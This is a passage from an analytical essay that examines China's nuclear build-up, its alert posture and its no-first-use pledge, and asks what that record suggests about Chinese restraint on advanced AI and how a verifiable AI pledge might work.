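Openness remains a weakness. After CNN reported a fuel leak inside a reactor at Taishan in 2021, the regulator took more than two days to publish a detailed explanation, a delay that Jeremy Gordon criticised in the trade press. The regulator also confirmed that it had approved a higher limit for radioactive gases in the coolant, according to S&P Global (2021). The plant had two minor incidents in 2026, both rated Level 0, the lowest level, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

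Nuclear power shows that China can manage a dangerous technology while expanding it quickly, which one would not expect from Drexel and Kelley's examples. But the nuclear industry had advantages that AI lacks. China borrowed reactor designs and safety standards from countries with decades of experience, and its regulator licenses each plant before construction and again before operation. No country has comparable experience with advanced AI, and nobody yet knows what a complete set of safety tests would include.

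### Which parts of the nuclear record still apply

Those who treat the nuclear record as a guide to AI can reply that the same few leaders decide on both technologies. Xi gives the missile force its orders, and in 2018 he told the Politburo that AI would affect whether China could seize a new technological and industrial revolution. His views about the United States, the reliability of subordinates and the value of agreements are presumably the same for AI as for missiles. The nuclear record is therefore plausibly some guide to AI decisions, but only to those that reach the top. These may include whether a weapon can fire without human approval, but not whether an engineer spends another week testing a model.

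The leaders' insistence on central control is the part of the nuclear record most likely to carry over to AI. It fits China's 2024 agreement with the United States that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan says that agreement took more than a year to negotiate. But insisting on central control would restrain military AI only where leaders understood what they were delegating.

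China's dislike of rules that keep it in an inferior position, such as the 1963 test ban treaty, should also carry over to AI. Its secrecy about military capabilities is likely to persist, which would make it harder for other countries to learn of an accident in time.

The small size of China's arsenal is a much weaker guide to how it would handle AI, because China has no comparable reason to stop at a modest level of AI. The no-first-use pledge doesn't cover accidents.

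## Whether the build-up of the 2020s ended the restraint

China's nuclear arsenal has at least doubled since 2019, so if restraint means owning few warheads, the restraint is over. But for decades restraint also meant storing warheads away from missiles and making no preparations to fight a limited nuclear war. China has changed less on those two points, where the evidence is also more limited.

### What China has built

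The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated that China had 410 nuclear warheads in January 2023 and 500 in January 2024. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of SIPRI's latest yearbook, put the total at about 600 in January 2025 and 620 in January 2026. They think China may have deployed up to 34 of the 620 and keeps the rest in storage. According to Cheng, SIPRI estimated that about 24 were deployed in 2024. The United States and Russia each have roughly 1,800 deployed, according to El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030*.

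China has added launchers faster than warheads. Since March 2020 it has been building three missile silo fields in its northern deserts, with 120 silos at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) also count 30 new silos for the older, liquid-fuelled DF-5 in the mountains of central-eastern China. The 350 new silos outnumber Russia's silo-based intercontinental missiles and equal about three-quarters of the American force.

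Many of the silos may be empty. The Pentagon says China has probably loaded missiles into more than 100 of the silos in the north. Kristensen and colleagues searched images from several commercial satellite companies and found no widespread loading, though they accept it could have happened unseen.

China has six Type 094 submarines with 12 missile tubes each, and is refitting them with the JL-3 missile, which has a range of roughly 10,000 kilometres. The JL-3 can reach the north-western United States from northern Chinese waters, but it can't reach the American mainland from the South China Sea, next to the submarines' main base. The submarines are also noisy, and their successor is behind schedule.

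The air force regained a nuclear role in about 2017–18, after decades without an active one. At a parade in September 2025, China showed the JL-1, a ballistic missile launched from the H-6N bomber. Kristensen and colleagues cautiously assume that China has 20 of these bombers, with up to 20 missiles. China therefore has nuclear forces on land, at sea and in the air, but the sea and air forces are small and limited.

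The regional missile force has also grown. The Pentagon counted 18 DF-26 launchers in 2018 and 300 in 2025. The DF-26 can reach Guam with either a nuclear or a conventional warhead.

### How outsiders count undeclared warheads

Satellites can photograph missile garages but not warheads in tunnels, so Kristensen and colleagues begin by estimating the number of launchers. China's missile bases follow standard layouts, which helps analysts work out roughly how many a brigade has. Parades and translated military texts help them identify the missiles. They then judge which launchers have a nuclear role and how many warheads each missile carries.

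Their published figures include over 400 warheads for intercontinental missiles, about 100 for regional missiles and up to 20 for bombers. One warhead for each submarine tube would add 72, bringing the sum to around 600, close to their total of 620.

Kristensen and colleagues also compare their warhead total with China's supply of fissile material. In 2023 the International Panel on Fissile Materials estimated that China had about 14 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 2.9 tonnes of plutonium for weapons. Kristensen and colleagues think this could support roughly 1,000 warheads, which implies about 2.9 kilograms of plutonium each. The comparison gives a rough upper limit on the arsenal but can't establish how many warheads China has made.

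The estimate of 620 Chinese warheads is weakest on the new silos. Kristensen and colleagues can reach the Pentagon's total of more than 600 from public evidence only by assigning up to 160 warheads to silos that may not all have missiles. About a quarter of the estimate therefore depends on an American government figure whose evidence is secret. A count based only on visible forces might be closer to 460.

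SIPRI's and the Pentagon's figures confirm each other less than they seem to. Kristensen and Korda wrote SIPRI's chapter and led the writing of another estimate, and they use the Pentagon's reports in both. From 2023 onwards, SIPRI's January figures closely follow those the Pentagon published the year before.

| Year | SIPRI, January | Pentagon, report published that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 290 | |
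| 2020 | | Low 200s |
| 2022 | | Over 400 |
| 2023 | 410 | Over 500 |
| 2024 | 500 | Over 600 |
| 2025 | 600 | Low 600s |
| 2026 | 620 | No edition by late November |

The figure for 2020 is probably lower than the one for 2019 because the two organisations counted different things. China almost certainly didn't dismantle 80 warheads. The Pentagon has often described its figures as counts of "operational" warheads. Kristensen and Korda include warheads that they think China has made for missiles not yet in service, and they used to include a small stock of aircraft bombs, which they now believe no longer exists.

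How much China's arsenal has grown depends on the starting estimate. It has slightly more than doubled from the 290 warheads that Zhang also gives for 2019, but roughly tripled from the Pentagon's estimate in the low 200s. The Pentagon's figures imply that China added about 100 warheads a year from 2020 to 2024, while SIPRI's imply an average of about 52 a year from 2019 to the start of 2025.

### The projection of 1,000 warheads

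The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. China would have to add 76 a year to go from 620 in January 2026 to 1,000 at the end of 2030. SIPRI's estimates imply that it added about 20 in 2025. At that pace, it would have about 720 at the end of 2030 and wouldn't reach 1,000 until around 2045.

American intelligence has kept the forecast anyway. James Adams, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress that China had over 600 warheads and planned about 400 more within five years, according to UNIAN's *Китай нарощує ракетний арсенал для рішучої бійки за Тайвань*. President Trump went much further after meeting Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen in November, saying that China will "catch us within 10 years" (Tang 2026, *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says*). To match the American stockpile of about 3,700 warheads in that time,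 China would have to add more than 300 a year, about three times its pace in the fastest years.

Kristensen and colleagues say the Pentagon's projection appears simply to extend the growth rate of 2019 to 2023 to the end of the decade. Extending the same rate to 2035 gives 1,500 warheads, a figure the Pentagon published in 2022 and then left out of its next three reports. Earlier American forecasts were too high. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it projected over 460 by 2020, more than twice the number the Pentagon announced in 2020.

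Counting launchers is another way to test the forecast. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China's intercontinental missiles would carry about 600 warheads if every northern silo held one single-warhead missile. Today's regional missiles, submarines and bombers would bring the total to roughly 800. If their estimate leaves out the 30 new DF-5 silos, those could add as many as 150, because one version of that missile can carry five warheads. China could pass 1,000, but only by filling nearly all its new silos and also either putting several warheads on more missiles or building more submarines and regional weapons.

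### Why production slowed

The Pentagon's 2025 *Annual Report to Congress* appeared that December, and journalists were still calling it the most recent edition in November 2026. It puts China's stockpile in the low 600s of warheads through 2024, so the count is about two years old. It also refers to "a slower rate of production" without explaining it.

SIPRI's small increase for 2025 may reflect the same information, so counting the two as two slow years in a row would be a mistake. An increase of 20 warheads is also only about 3 per cent of the stockpile, well within the uncertainty of the estimates.

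If the slowdown is real, the best explanation is that China made warheads faster than it could field missiles to carry them. The Pentagon counts 550 launchers for intercontinental missiles but 400 missiles, and according to UNIAN the number of missiles didn't grow in 2025. Construction continues at all three silo fields. Kristensen and colleagues think China has probably already produced warheads for missiles that it has yet to field. If so, warhead production could speed up again once the silos are ready.

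Corruption may have caused some of the delay. In early 2024 American officials disclosed intelligence that some silo lids didn't work properly, and satellites then photographed covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen, probably for repairs. China had removed the missile force's commander and political commissar in July 2023. Li Shangfu, the defence minister and a former head of military procurement, lost his post that October.

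A shortage of plutonium is less likely to be the reason so far, because the existing stock should be enough for about 1,000 warheads. It could matter later, since the Pentagon expects China to need new plutonium this decade. China is building two fast-breeder reactors at Xiapu that, by some estimates, could produce over 330 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year, enough for more than 110 warheads at 2.9 kilograms each. China says the reactors are civilian, and some experts consider such reactors a very inefficient source of weapons plutonium. In early 2026 it was still unclear whether the first was generating electricity. Zhang thinks people overestimate how much of a constraint fissile material is.

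Xi may also have decided that China has nearly enough nuclear weapons, though no public evidence shows this. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) noted that the Pentagon's latest report on China's military emphasised Trump's efforts to stabilise relations with China more than the military threat. But the report still described a "massive nuclear expansion" and kept its projection of 1,000 warheads, so its change in tone is not a good reason to think Xi has made that decision.

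### Survivability, parity or coercion

Analysts explain the build-up in three main ways, each of which implies a different force. Zhang and others think China wants enough weapons for some to survive an American first strike. Some American officials think it wants a force equal to that of the United States. Others think it wants to use nuclear threats against its neighbours or prepare for a limited nuclear war, most likely over Taiwan.

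| Reading | Warhead numbers | Readiness | Short-range weapons | Early warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survivability | Growth until retaliation is secure, then a halt | Some missiles ready, most warheads in storage | Few | Valuable, since China could fire before losing its silos |
| Parity | Growth towards the American total | Many deployed warheads | Possible but not essential | Likely, since both larger powers have it |
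| Coercion or limited war | Variety matters more than the total | Regional units with warheads at hand | Many, including low-yield ones | Useful but not essential |

Parity in warheads is the easiest to judge. Even 1,500 Chinese warheads in 2035 would be less than half the current American stockpile, and Kristensen and colleagues find no evidence that the expansion will end in parity. Cheng also concludes that China probably isn't seeking parity. When asked about the gap in 2021, Lieutenant General Thomas Bussiere, then deputy commander of US Strategic Command, said his command didn't treat the matter as "purely a numbers game". Readiness and weapon quality do matter, but China is even further behind in deployed warheads than in total warheads.

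The number of missiles is better evidence for parity. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China already has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia, and that it could have at least as many of the missiles by around 2030. Its warhead total could rise quickly if it later put several warheads on each missile. For example, putting three warheads in each northern silo instead of one would add 640. But the Pentagon identifies the missiles in the silos as part of the DF-31 family, which Kristensen and colleagues believe carries a single warhead.

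The silos' location fits well with the view that China built them to help its missiles survive an attack. They are deeper inside China than nearly all its older intercontinental missile bases, and American conventional cruise missiles can't reach them. The United States would probably have to use nuclear weapons to destroy them. Assigning two warheads to each of the 320 northern silos would take 640, more than a third of the warheads it has deployed.

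Some Chinese military researchers also doubt that China's missiles would survive an American strike guided by AI. Their doubts appear in a *New York Times* investigation of more than 100 recent Chinese studies, which La Nouvelle Tribune summarises in *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026). Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science wrote that AI could cut the American nuclear decision process from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. According to the newspaper, such fears could make China less willing to limit its arsenal.

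This directly links American AI to Chinese nuclear policy, in the way the adversary explanation would predict. But the evidence is limited, because the investigation found no official statement of the fear and no proof that AI can already find hidden or mobile missiles. Worries about the AI of the mid-2020s also can't explain the scale of China's force, which Zhang says China set in 2015–16.

### Signs of a move to launch on warning

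Silos are fixed targets, so a country with hundreds of them has good reason to want the option of launching its missiles before they are hit. The Pentagon believes China intends to adopt this posture, known as launch on warning, and Cheng finds evidence of that intention in both equipment and military writing.

Cheng lists three satellites that analysts believe detect missile launches, although China calls them communications satellites. The Pentagon's later count is probably five. China also has large ground radars in at least five places, from Xinjiang in the west to Heilongjiang in the north-east. The Defense Intelligence Agency judged in 2024 that China was preparing its newer silos for early-warning counterstrike, but it is unclear how many of them China will use this way.

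Training also suggests this, though less clearly. In an exercise in November 2021, officers told a missile battalion that an enemy strike would destroy it in five minutes. The usual response was to evacuate, but the commander ordered his troops to launch from where they were. The published account didn't specify whether the battalion's missiles were nuclear.

The 2013 edition of *Science of Military Strategy* explicitly described launching a counterstrike before enemy warheads explode. The 2020 edition dropped the passage but called for a high state of alert. Cheng thinks China left it out to avoid committing itself to the practice. That is possible, but the omission alone is weak evidence. Articles published between 2016 and 2020 by engineers at the missile force's university are more useful, since they assess the systems that such a counterstrike would need.

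Kristensen and colleagues are more cautious than the Pentagon. They say the same equipment and drills could simply let China disperse its missiles and launch quickly in a crisis, without relying on a warning. They also point out that the United States and Russia have long kept silo-based missiles and early-warning systems, which both countries call stabilising.

China still has little of the peacetime readiness that launch on warning requires. It apparently keeps all but a few dozen of its warheads in storage, and early warning of an attack doesn't allow a nuclear counterstrike with missiles that have no warheads. In April 2026 it told other governments that its forces stay at a "moderate level of alert" and raise it only on orders from the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the armed forces. Kristensen and colleagues think the recent purges make Xi less likely to hand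 warheads to the missile force in normal times. If they are right, the old insistence on central control is now slowing a change that China's engineers have prepared for.

As far as outsiders can tell, China has most of the equipment in place but has not adopted the practice. This fits the survivability reading better than the other two. But China could adopt the practice faster than it could build new silos, because the warheads and missiles already exist.

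### Weapons for a limited war

The evidence that China is preparing for limited nuclear war centres on the DF-26, an accurate missile that can strike American bases in Guam and north-east Asia. Crews can reportedly switch it between nuclear and conventional warheads in the field. The Pentagon says China is probably pursuing warheads with yields below 10 kilotons, less than the Hiroshima bomb, and that the DF-26 and a new bomber-launched missile would be suitable for carrying them. China might not need a new design, because it could disable the second stage of an existing warhead, much as the United States did with one of its submarine warheads.

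The DF-26 numbers don't yet look like preparation for a regional nuclear war. Kristensen and colleagues assign about 100 warheads to the 300 launchers. For 2024, SIPRI assigned nuclear missions to half of 216 launchers, or 108, according to figures Cheng cites. Both estimates are uncertain, but they suggest that most of the growth in the DF-26 force has been conventional.

Cheng notes that American intelligence agencies also worried for four decades about a Chinese tactical nuclear arsenal, but it didn't appear. China tested a neutron bomb in 1988 and never deployed it. The defence analyst Jonathan Ray plausibly explains it as a "technology reserve", meaning that China develops what its rivals have, then decides whether its situation calls for deployment. China could treat a low-yield warhead the same way, so evidence that it had developed one would not show that it planned to use one.

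Chinese writers disagree about whether anyone could keep a nuclear war limited. Some army authors warn that an enemy couldn't tell a tactical warhead from a strategic one and that escalation would get out of control. Others praise the precision and flexibility of small weapons, and a 2024 RAND study suggests that Chinese experts may be more confident about controlling escalation than they used to be. The Pentagon finds growing comfort with escalation in army texts published since 2022, but this finding is mainly about conventional war.

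Coercion doesn't require small weapons. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, argued in 2021 that China's nuclear forces were developing in ways that would deter foreign intervention and give it more freedom to fight a conventional war over Taiwan. A large force that can survive a first strike would do this even if China never threatened to use nuclear weapons first. The same silos can protect China from American nuclear threats and make an attack on Taiwan less dangerous for Beijing. The hardware is therefore evidence against the view that China is seeking parity in warheads, and limited evidence that it is preparing to fight a nuclear war. It doesn't show whether China wants a survivable force only for defense or also plans to exploit it for coercion.

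### Which explanation predicted the build-up

The three explanations of China's old restraint made different predictions about when it would end.

| Explanation | Expected large growth? | When? | What kind? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' beliefs | No | Never, or under a leader who thought differently | Modest additions to keep retaliation possible | Wrong about size, partly right about posture |
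| Constraints | Yes | As money and technology allowed | Growth in most types of weapon, with no obvious stopping point | Right about direction, poor on timing |
| Main adversary | Yes, if the threat grew | After the United States became the main enemy | Long-range forces that can survive a first strike | Best fit, but mostly fitted afterwards |

Supporters of the belief explanation, which attributes China's restraint to its leaders' views on nuclear weapons, made their largest error by forecasting only modest growth in the arsenal. They predicted more accurately how China would handle the weapons, since most warheads are still in storage and China shows no sign of seeking numerical parity. If Xi's beliefs differ from Mao's and Deng's, that would fit the timing of the build-up, but a forecast about AI would then have to start from his views rather than from sixty years of Chinese policy.

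China did build more as it grew richer, as the constraint explanation predicted, but poverty and other constraints had disappeared long before the build-up. China already had the plutonium for about 1,000 warheads when it stopped producing it for weapons. Zhang adds that the new force uses warhead designs that China completed before it stopped testing in 1996. So for more than twenty years China had the designs and plutonium for a much larger arsenal but built fewer than 300 warheads. A lack of suitable missiles may have held it back, because its first road-mobile intercontinental missile appeared only in 2006 and couldn't reach the American mainland. That still leaves the long gap between 2006 and 2020 to explain. Corruption and unfinished silos could be new constraints that explain the recent slowdown, but the constraint explanation is hard to test if a new obstacle can be cited whenever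 the arsenal's growth slows.

The adversary explanation roughly fits the timing and the type of weapon. Zhang says most of China's warheads in 2019 were on missiles that couldn't reach the continental United States. Now about two-thirds are for intercontinental missiles. The new silos, the longer-range submarine missile and the early-warning system all address the danger of an American first strike. But Zhang published his account in December 2026, when the result was already known. The slowdown also fits his account slightly less well, because nothing suggests that China's leaders felt safer in 2024. His account can explain the slowdown only if missiles and silos have fallen behind warheads.

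The build-up weakens the forecast that China would be habitually cautious about AI more than it strengthens the forecast that China would be opportunistic. China expanded the weapons its leaders had once kept few, so a general preference for holding back can't fully explain its earlier restraint. But it began many years after it could have, and it mostly expanded the forces that matter against its main rival. Opportunism would still be a good description if China turned out to want the larger arsenal mainly as cover for using force against Taiwan.

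### What would separate the remaining explanations

The adversary and constraint explanations are both still possible, as is Zhao's view that the arsenal is meant to make Washington treat China as an equal. The next few years should produce better evidence than the last few, because China could soon finish its present programme and stop.

Zhang's explanation will look strong if China fills its silos with single-warhead missiles and levels off at around 800 to 1,000 warheads. The constraint and status explanations will look better if China goes far beyond that without any new threat from American missile defences or counterforce weapons. David Logan and Phillip Saunders, whose work Cheng cites, think China could eventually seek parity if its leaders decided that great-power status required a much larger force.

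Plutonium production should give some warning of a large build-up. To add more than 1,000 warheads by 2035, China would need new plutonium, which it would have to produce in the Xiapu reactors and extract from their spent fuel at the plants it is building in Gansu. But a civilian programme would use the same plants. China hasn't reported its separated civilian plutonium to the IAEA since 2017, so outsiders have lost one of the few official figures that could help them distinguish military from civilian use.

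Changes to the missiles in the silos would also matter. A switch from the DF-31 to the larger DF-41, which can carry up to three warheads, would let China add warheads quickly without building more silos. The strongest sign of planning for limited nuclear war would be a change in the regional force. Analysts should look for nuclear warheads stored with DF-26 brigades in peacetime, exercises in which those brigades practice using them, and public displays of a low-yield weapon, since China would have little reason to hide one it wanted to use as a threat.

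## How far the no-first-use pledge binds China

No inspector can check what a government will do in a future war, so other countries have had to take China's no-first-use pledge largely on trust. A Chinese promise to hold back on dangerous AI could be just as hard to check, so whether the nuclear pledge has constrained China is some guide to what an AI pledge would be worth.

China's no-first-use pledge may be honest without being binding. Its leaders may see no use in striking first, in which case the pledge describes their view but wouldn't hold them back if that view changed. Cunningham and Fravel spoke to 24 members of China's nuclear strategy community for a 2019 article, which the news outlet The World summarises. The prevailing view was that nobody could keep a nuclear war limited, because after one nuclear strike both sides would hurry to escalate before losing their arsenals. A government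 that believes this has little reason to fire first at the United States, even without a pledge.

### What China's forces show

For decades China's forces were not ready to break the pledge, as they probably would have been if it were only words. China kept its warheads apart from its missiles, and its military texts described no nuclear campaign except retaliation. One of those texts, the missile force's 2004 manual, is better evidence than a white paper because its circulation was restricted and the officers who wrote it were not trying to reassure foreigners. But Cunningham and Fravel could not interview the force's planners or operators, and a secret plan would not appear in a manual.

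Training also fits the pledge. Cheng cites Tong Zhao's finding that the missile force practises for launches after an enemy has used nuclear weapons, including amid radioactive contamination. Troops who can launch after an attack could also launch before one, so the exercises don't rule out first use.

Cheng also looked for five signs that China was moving away from the pledge. She found two of them. China had mounted warheads on some missiles and held drills at high alert, but both would also help it retaliate faster. She found no exercises built around first use, no lasting omission of the pledge from official statements and no growth in the minority of Chinese writers who want to drop it.

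The 2013 defence white paper left out the no-first-use pledge, and James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment noticed that Xi had not mentioned it in a speech to the missile force the previous December. Major General Yao Yunzhu replied that the white paper had a new format. The 2019 and 2025 white papers both include the pledge. Cheng thinks Beijing now knows how closely Americans read these documents, so another omission would probably be deliberate.

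### The alert of October 1969

The pledge faced its most severe known test in 1969, after border clashes with the Soviet Union. Soviet officials asked foreign governments how they would react to a nuclear first strike on China, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2023), and news of the inquiries convinced China's leaders the threat was real. According to O'Neill's *Nixon intervention saved China from Soviet nuclear attack*, Mao left Beijing for Wuhan. His deputy, Lin Biao, moved to Suzhou and ordered 940,000 soldiers, 4,000 aircraft and 600 vessels to scatter from their bases.

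On 18 October 1969 China put its nuclear forces on full alert, the only time it is known to have done so, according to CNA (2010), an American defence research organisation. *Le conflit sino-soviétique de 1969*, an article on the French military history site Theatrum Belli, says that crews assembled the warheads and prepared the missiles for firing. China's leaders feared that Moscow would use upcoming border talks as cover for a surprise strike, though CNA says they had little reliable evidence for this. The Soviet negotiators arrived in Beijing on 20 October, and no attack came.

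China expected a nuclear attack and still did not fire first. This is only weak evidence that the pledge binds China, because China had no missile that could reach Moscow and a strike on the Soviet Far East would have risked China's own destruction. The alert also suggests that China can end its peacetime arrangements quickly. If the French account is right, China kept its warheads apart from its missiles only until its leaders became frightened, and their fear was probably mistaken. Soviet intelligence could easily have mistaken preparations to retaliate for preparations to attack.

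### Conventional attacks on nuclear forces

The 1964 wording has no exceptions, so if an enemy began destroying Chinese nuclear missiles with conventional weapons, China could not reply with nuclear weapons without breaking its promise. But if it waited, it might have none left.

Chinese specialists argued over this in the mid-2000s, when they were also worried about conventional strikes on targets such as the Three Gorges Dam. In the 2004 manual, missile force officers suggested publicly lowering the threshold for nuclear use as one way to deter such attacks. According to Cheng, the situations they had in mind included invasion, threats to the regime, and conventional attacks on nuclear plants, energy infrastructure or major cities.

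The leadership kept the pledge but, according to Cunningham and Fravel, has allowed "limited ambiguity" about how it applies. Experts they interviewed in Beijing in 2014 said the government had decided how to respond to a conventional attack on its nuclear forces but would not publish the decision. Some thought China might use nuclear weapons if such an attack had effects like those of a nuclear strike, such as spreading radiation or destroying its ability to retaliate.

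Some of this ambiguity may be deliberate. The army's 2013 strategy text advises that having different people speak with different voices can sometimes deter an enemy better than a single message. Foreign readers therefore can't take either the reassuring Chinese experts or the threatening ones at face value. Cunningham and Fravel warn that the ambiguity could backfire by encouraging the United States to plan the strikes that China wants to deter.

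The US Defense Intelligence Agency judges in *Nuclear Challenges* (2024) that, despite its no-first-use pledge, China would probably consider a nuclear strike if a non-nuclear attack threatened its nuclear forces or their command system. The agency thinks China would probably also consider one if a conventional defeat in Taiwan gravely threatened the regime's survival.

Other official bodies have said much the same, but they may not have reached the judgement independently. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2024) quotes nearly identical wording from the Pentagon's 2022 report on China's military, and Mount quotes it from a congressional commission in 2023. In 2022 the Pentagon referred to a defeat that threatened China's survival, but in 2024 the intelligence agency referred to a defeat in Taiwan that threatened the regime's survival, which is easier to imagine.

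The claim is modest, because considering nuclear use is very different from planning it. Almost any government would consider using its nuclear weapons if it were about to lose them. The Defense Intelligence Agency also calls the no-first-use policy consistent with China's approach to using nuclear force.

Other American doubts concern what the pledge covers. Mount reports that experts question whether it would hold if an enemy occupied territory that China claims. China also hasn't clarified whether allies under the US nuclear umbrella count as non-nuclear states. Admiral Charles Richard, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress that he could "drive a truck through" the policy.

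### The strain of a faster alert

China's apparent move towards launch on warning makes the pledge harder to keep, even for leaders who mean it. If China fires while an enemy's nuclear missiles are in flight, the enemy has used nuclear weapons first and China has kept the pledge. But Cheng warns that the posture makes mistakes more likely, such as reacting to a false alarm or taking a conventional missile strike for a nuclear one. Either mistake would make China the first to use nuclear weapons. One of Cunningham and Fravel's interviewees said China would not know whether an attack was aimed at a nuclear or a conventional target until the missile arrived. Several interviewees thought launch on warning would violate the pledge, while the 2013 strategy text treats the two as compatible.

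China's nuclear build-up also raises doubt about the pledge. Pan Zhenqiang, a retired general who supports the pledge, argued in 2018 that China would have to expand its arsenal greatly before it could abandon no first use. Mount points out that China has since begun such an expansion. A larger arsenal makes first use more practical but doesn't show that China intends it, and China still has far too few warheads to disarm the United States.

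### How Chinese experts reply

Niu says China has never used nuclear threats or signals in a conflict or dispute with another country. An army officer came close in 2005, when he said China would use nuclear weapons if it lost a conventional war over Taiwan. One of Cunningham and Fravel's interviewees said the government had distanced itself from the remark.

Chinese experts also argue that the build-up makes the pledge safer. Niu explains that a country with few warheads is under pressure to use them before it loses them, whereas a country with more can wait. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about conventional attacks. The same experts' claim that a larger arsenal makes launch on warning less likely is less convincing, because the United States keeps that option with a far larger arsenal than China's.

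Other defenders of the pledge say that China would gain nothing by dropping it. They point out that NATO expanded even after Russia abandoned its no-first-use policy in 1993. Sun Xiangli, a leading Chinese arms control expert, argues that forces built to survive a nuclear attack would more easily survive a conventional one, so there is less need for an exception to the pledge. Song Minghang, a master's student whose work Cheng cites, analysed a Chinese first strike on the United States and found that missile defences would stop all but a few missiles. Song supports keeping the pledge but thinks it can never be fully credible, because any country facing destruction would do whatever it thought necessary.

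### Four kinds of costly signal

Niu also argues that China has repeated the pledge and promoted it abroad so often that breaking it would now hurt China. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, call this kind of commitment "tying hands" and compare it with three other costly signals. Their paper is about how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They don't classify China's nuclear policy or propose a Chinese AI pledge, so applying their categories to either goes beyond their argument.

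The categories depend on when a government pays the cost and whether its later conduct changes what it pays.

| Signal | When the government pays | Effect of later conduct | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | It pays only if it breaks its word | A public promise |
| Sunk cost | At once | None | Spending on mobilising troops |
| Instalment cost | Later, often repeatedly | None | Maintaining a nuclear base abroad |
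| Reducible cost | At once | It recovers some of the cost by doing what it said | Building bomb shelters to show willingness to fight |

A signal separates peaceful states from aggressive ones only if an aggressive state would be less willing to send it. Patell and Guest think this is hard to achieve when AI might give one country overwhelming power. An aggressive state would have even more reason than a peaceful one to keep its rivals calm until it was ready, so it would accept sunk and instalment costs too. Tying hands fails if dominance is worth more to a state than a good reputation. They call this the power shift problem, because a cost that is large today may be trivial to a state once it is dominant.

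They also describe a type shift problem, where a government's intentions can change after it has sent the signal. China's nuclear pledge has this problem too, since Mao's government made it and Xi would decide whether to keep it.

### Classifying the pledge, the storage and the small force

The pledge alone binds China by putting its reputation as a responsible nuclear power at risk, and China loses nothing unless it breaks the pledge. That risk might restrain leaders in a minor crisis, but it would matter very little to leaders who thought defeat would end their rule. Public opinion probably adds little restraint, since Chinese citizens can't vote their leaders out. According to Pan, opposition to the pledge was popular during a period of rising nationalism.

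Storing warheads away from missiles is mainly an instalment cost, because each day China accepts a slower and more vulnerable force, whatever it does later. A patient aggressor might accept that too, but the missiles also can't carry out a nuclear attack until crews fit the warheads, and foreign intelligence might notice the preparations. In this respect storage resembles what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, an action that makes breaking a promise difficult or impossible, though this effect lasts only while the warheads stay in storage.

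Storage is less informative about motives. If China's leaders mainly wanted to stop their own officers from launching a weapon, storage served that purpose and was a smaller sacrifice than it appeared. Whatever the reason, it still gave other countries some protection against a surprise attack.

Keeping the force small was also an instalment cost, because every year China accepted the danger of losing it to an attack. But a small force saved money, and a government that has one may be tempted to fire before an enemy destroys it. The size of China's force was therefore a weaker signal that it would not strike first than the way it stored its warheads.

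China's spending on tunnels and mobile launchers is probably the closest it comes to a reducible cost. These help missiles survive an attack, so a country gets more back from the spending if it waits to be attacked than if it fires first.

### A promise about AI

If China promised not to train any AI system that could disable a national power grid without human help, the promise by itself would bind China less than the nuclear pledge does. Other countries would know almost at once if China exploded a nuclear weapon, but a laboratory could train the forbidden system in secret.

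How much the threat to its reputation deters China therefore depends on the chance of discovery. To use invented numbers, if China would gain 20 points by breaking the promise and lose 50 if exposed, it would have reason to keep its word only if the chance of exposure were above 40 per cent. If the AI system offered a decisive advantage worth 1,000 points, even certain exposure would not deter China. This is why the power shift problem matters more for AI than the wording of a promise does.

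The 2024 agreement between Xi and Biden that humans must control nuclear weapons was a bare promise of this kind. Jake Sullivan said he wasn't claiming that anyone had been about to hand control to AI, according to CEPA, a Washington research institute. A government gives up little when it promises not to do something it has no plans to do. Likewise, China would give up little by agreeing to a limit on AI capability if its developers were still far from reaching it, but agreeing once they were close would be much stronger evidence of restraint.

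The promise would also need a limit that others could check before training began. Nobody can test a system that doesn't exist yet, so the agreement might have to limit the computation used for training. Suppose experts estimated that the forbidden ability required 10²⁷ calculations, and one chip could perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. A cluster of 100,000 chips would need about 290 days. If better training methods halved the requirement, the same cluster would need about 145 days, so the limit would have to fall as methods improved.

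China could make the promise about as informative as warheads in storage by keeping its chips apart. For example, it could allow no more than 5,000 at any site and leave out the fast connections needed to train one model across several sites. A single site would then need almost 16 years to train the forbidden system. The chips could still run existing models for customers, so a government that meant to keep the promise would lose relatively little. Breaking it would require bringing chips together or building new connections, which inspectors might have weeks or months to notice.

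This would work only if other countries could find the chips. Patell and Guest say rivals would need confidence that known AI systems lack the dangerous ability and that no powerful systems are hidden. The second condition could require governments to track large amounts of computing power. Secrecy would do more damage here than it does to the nuclear pledge. A few hidden warheads would not make it sensible for China to strike the United States first, but one hidden cluster of chips could train the forbidden system. China would also have to bind its companies and promise not to steal or copy such a system from abroad.

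A deposit could strengthen the promise. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could place assets in escrow, which it would lose if it broke its commitment and recover otherwise. In the example, if the chance of exposure were only 30 per cent, the expected loss of reputation would be 15 points, less than the 20 China would gain by cheating. A deposit of about 17 points, forfeited on exposure, would raise the total expected loss to about 20. If China expected to gain 1,000 points, no realistic deposit would be large enough.

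Rivals may not need complete reassurance. Patell and Guest argue that a country unsure whether AI can bring dominance, or whether its rival wants dominance, needs less evidence of restraint than one certain of both. Separated chips could therefore be useful without proving China's good intentions, if they gave other governments enough warning to respond. But China's government has long held that openness about intentions matters most, so it would probably offer a promise before it accepted inspections.

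## Exports, nuclear tests and arms control talks

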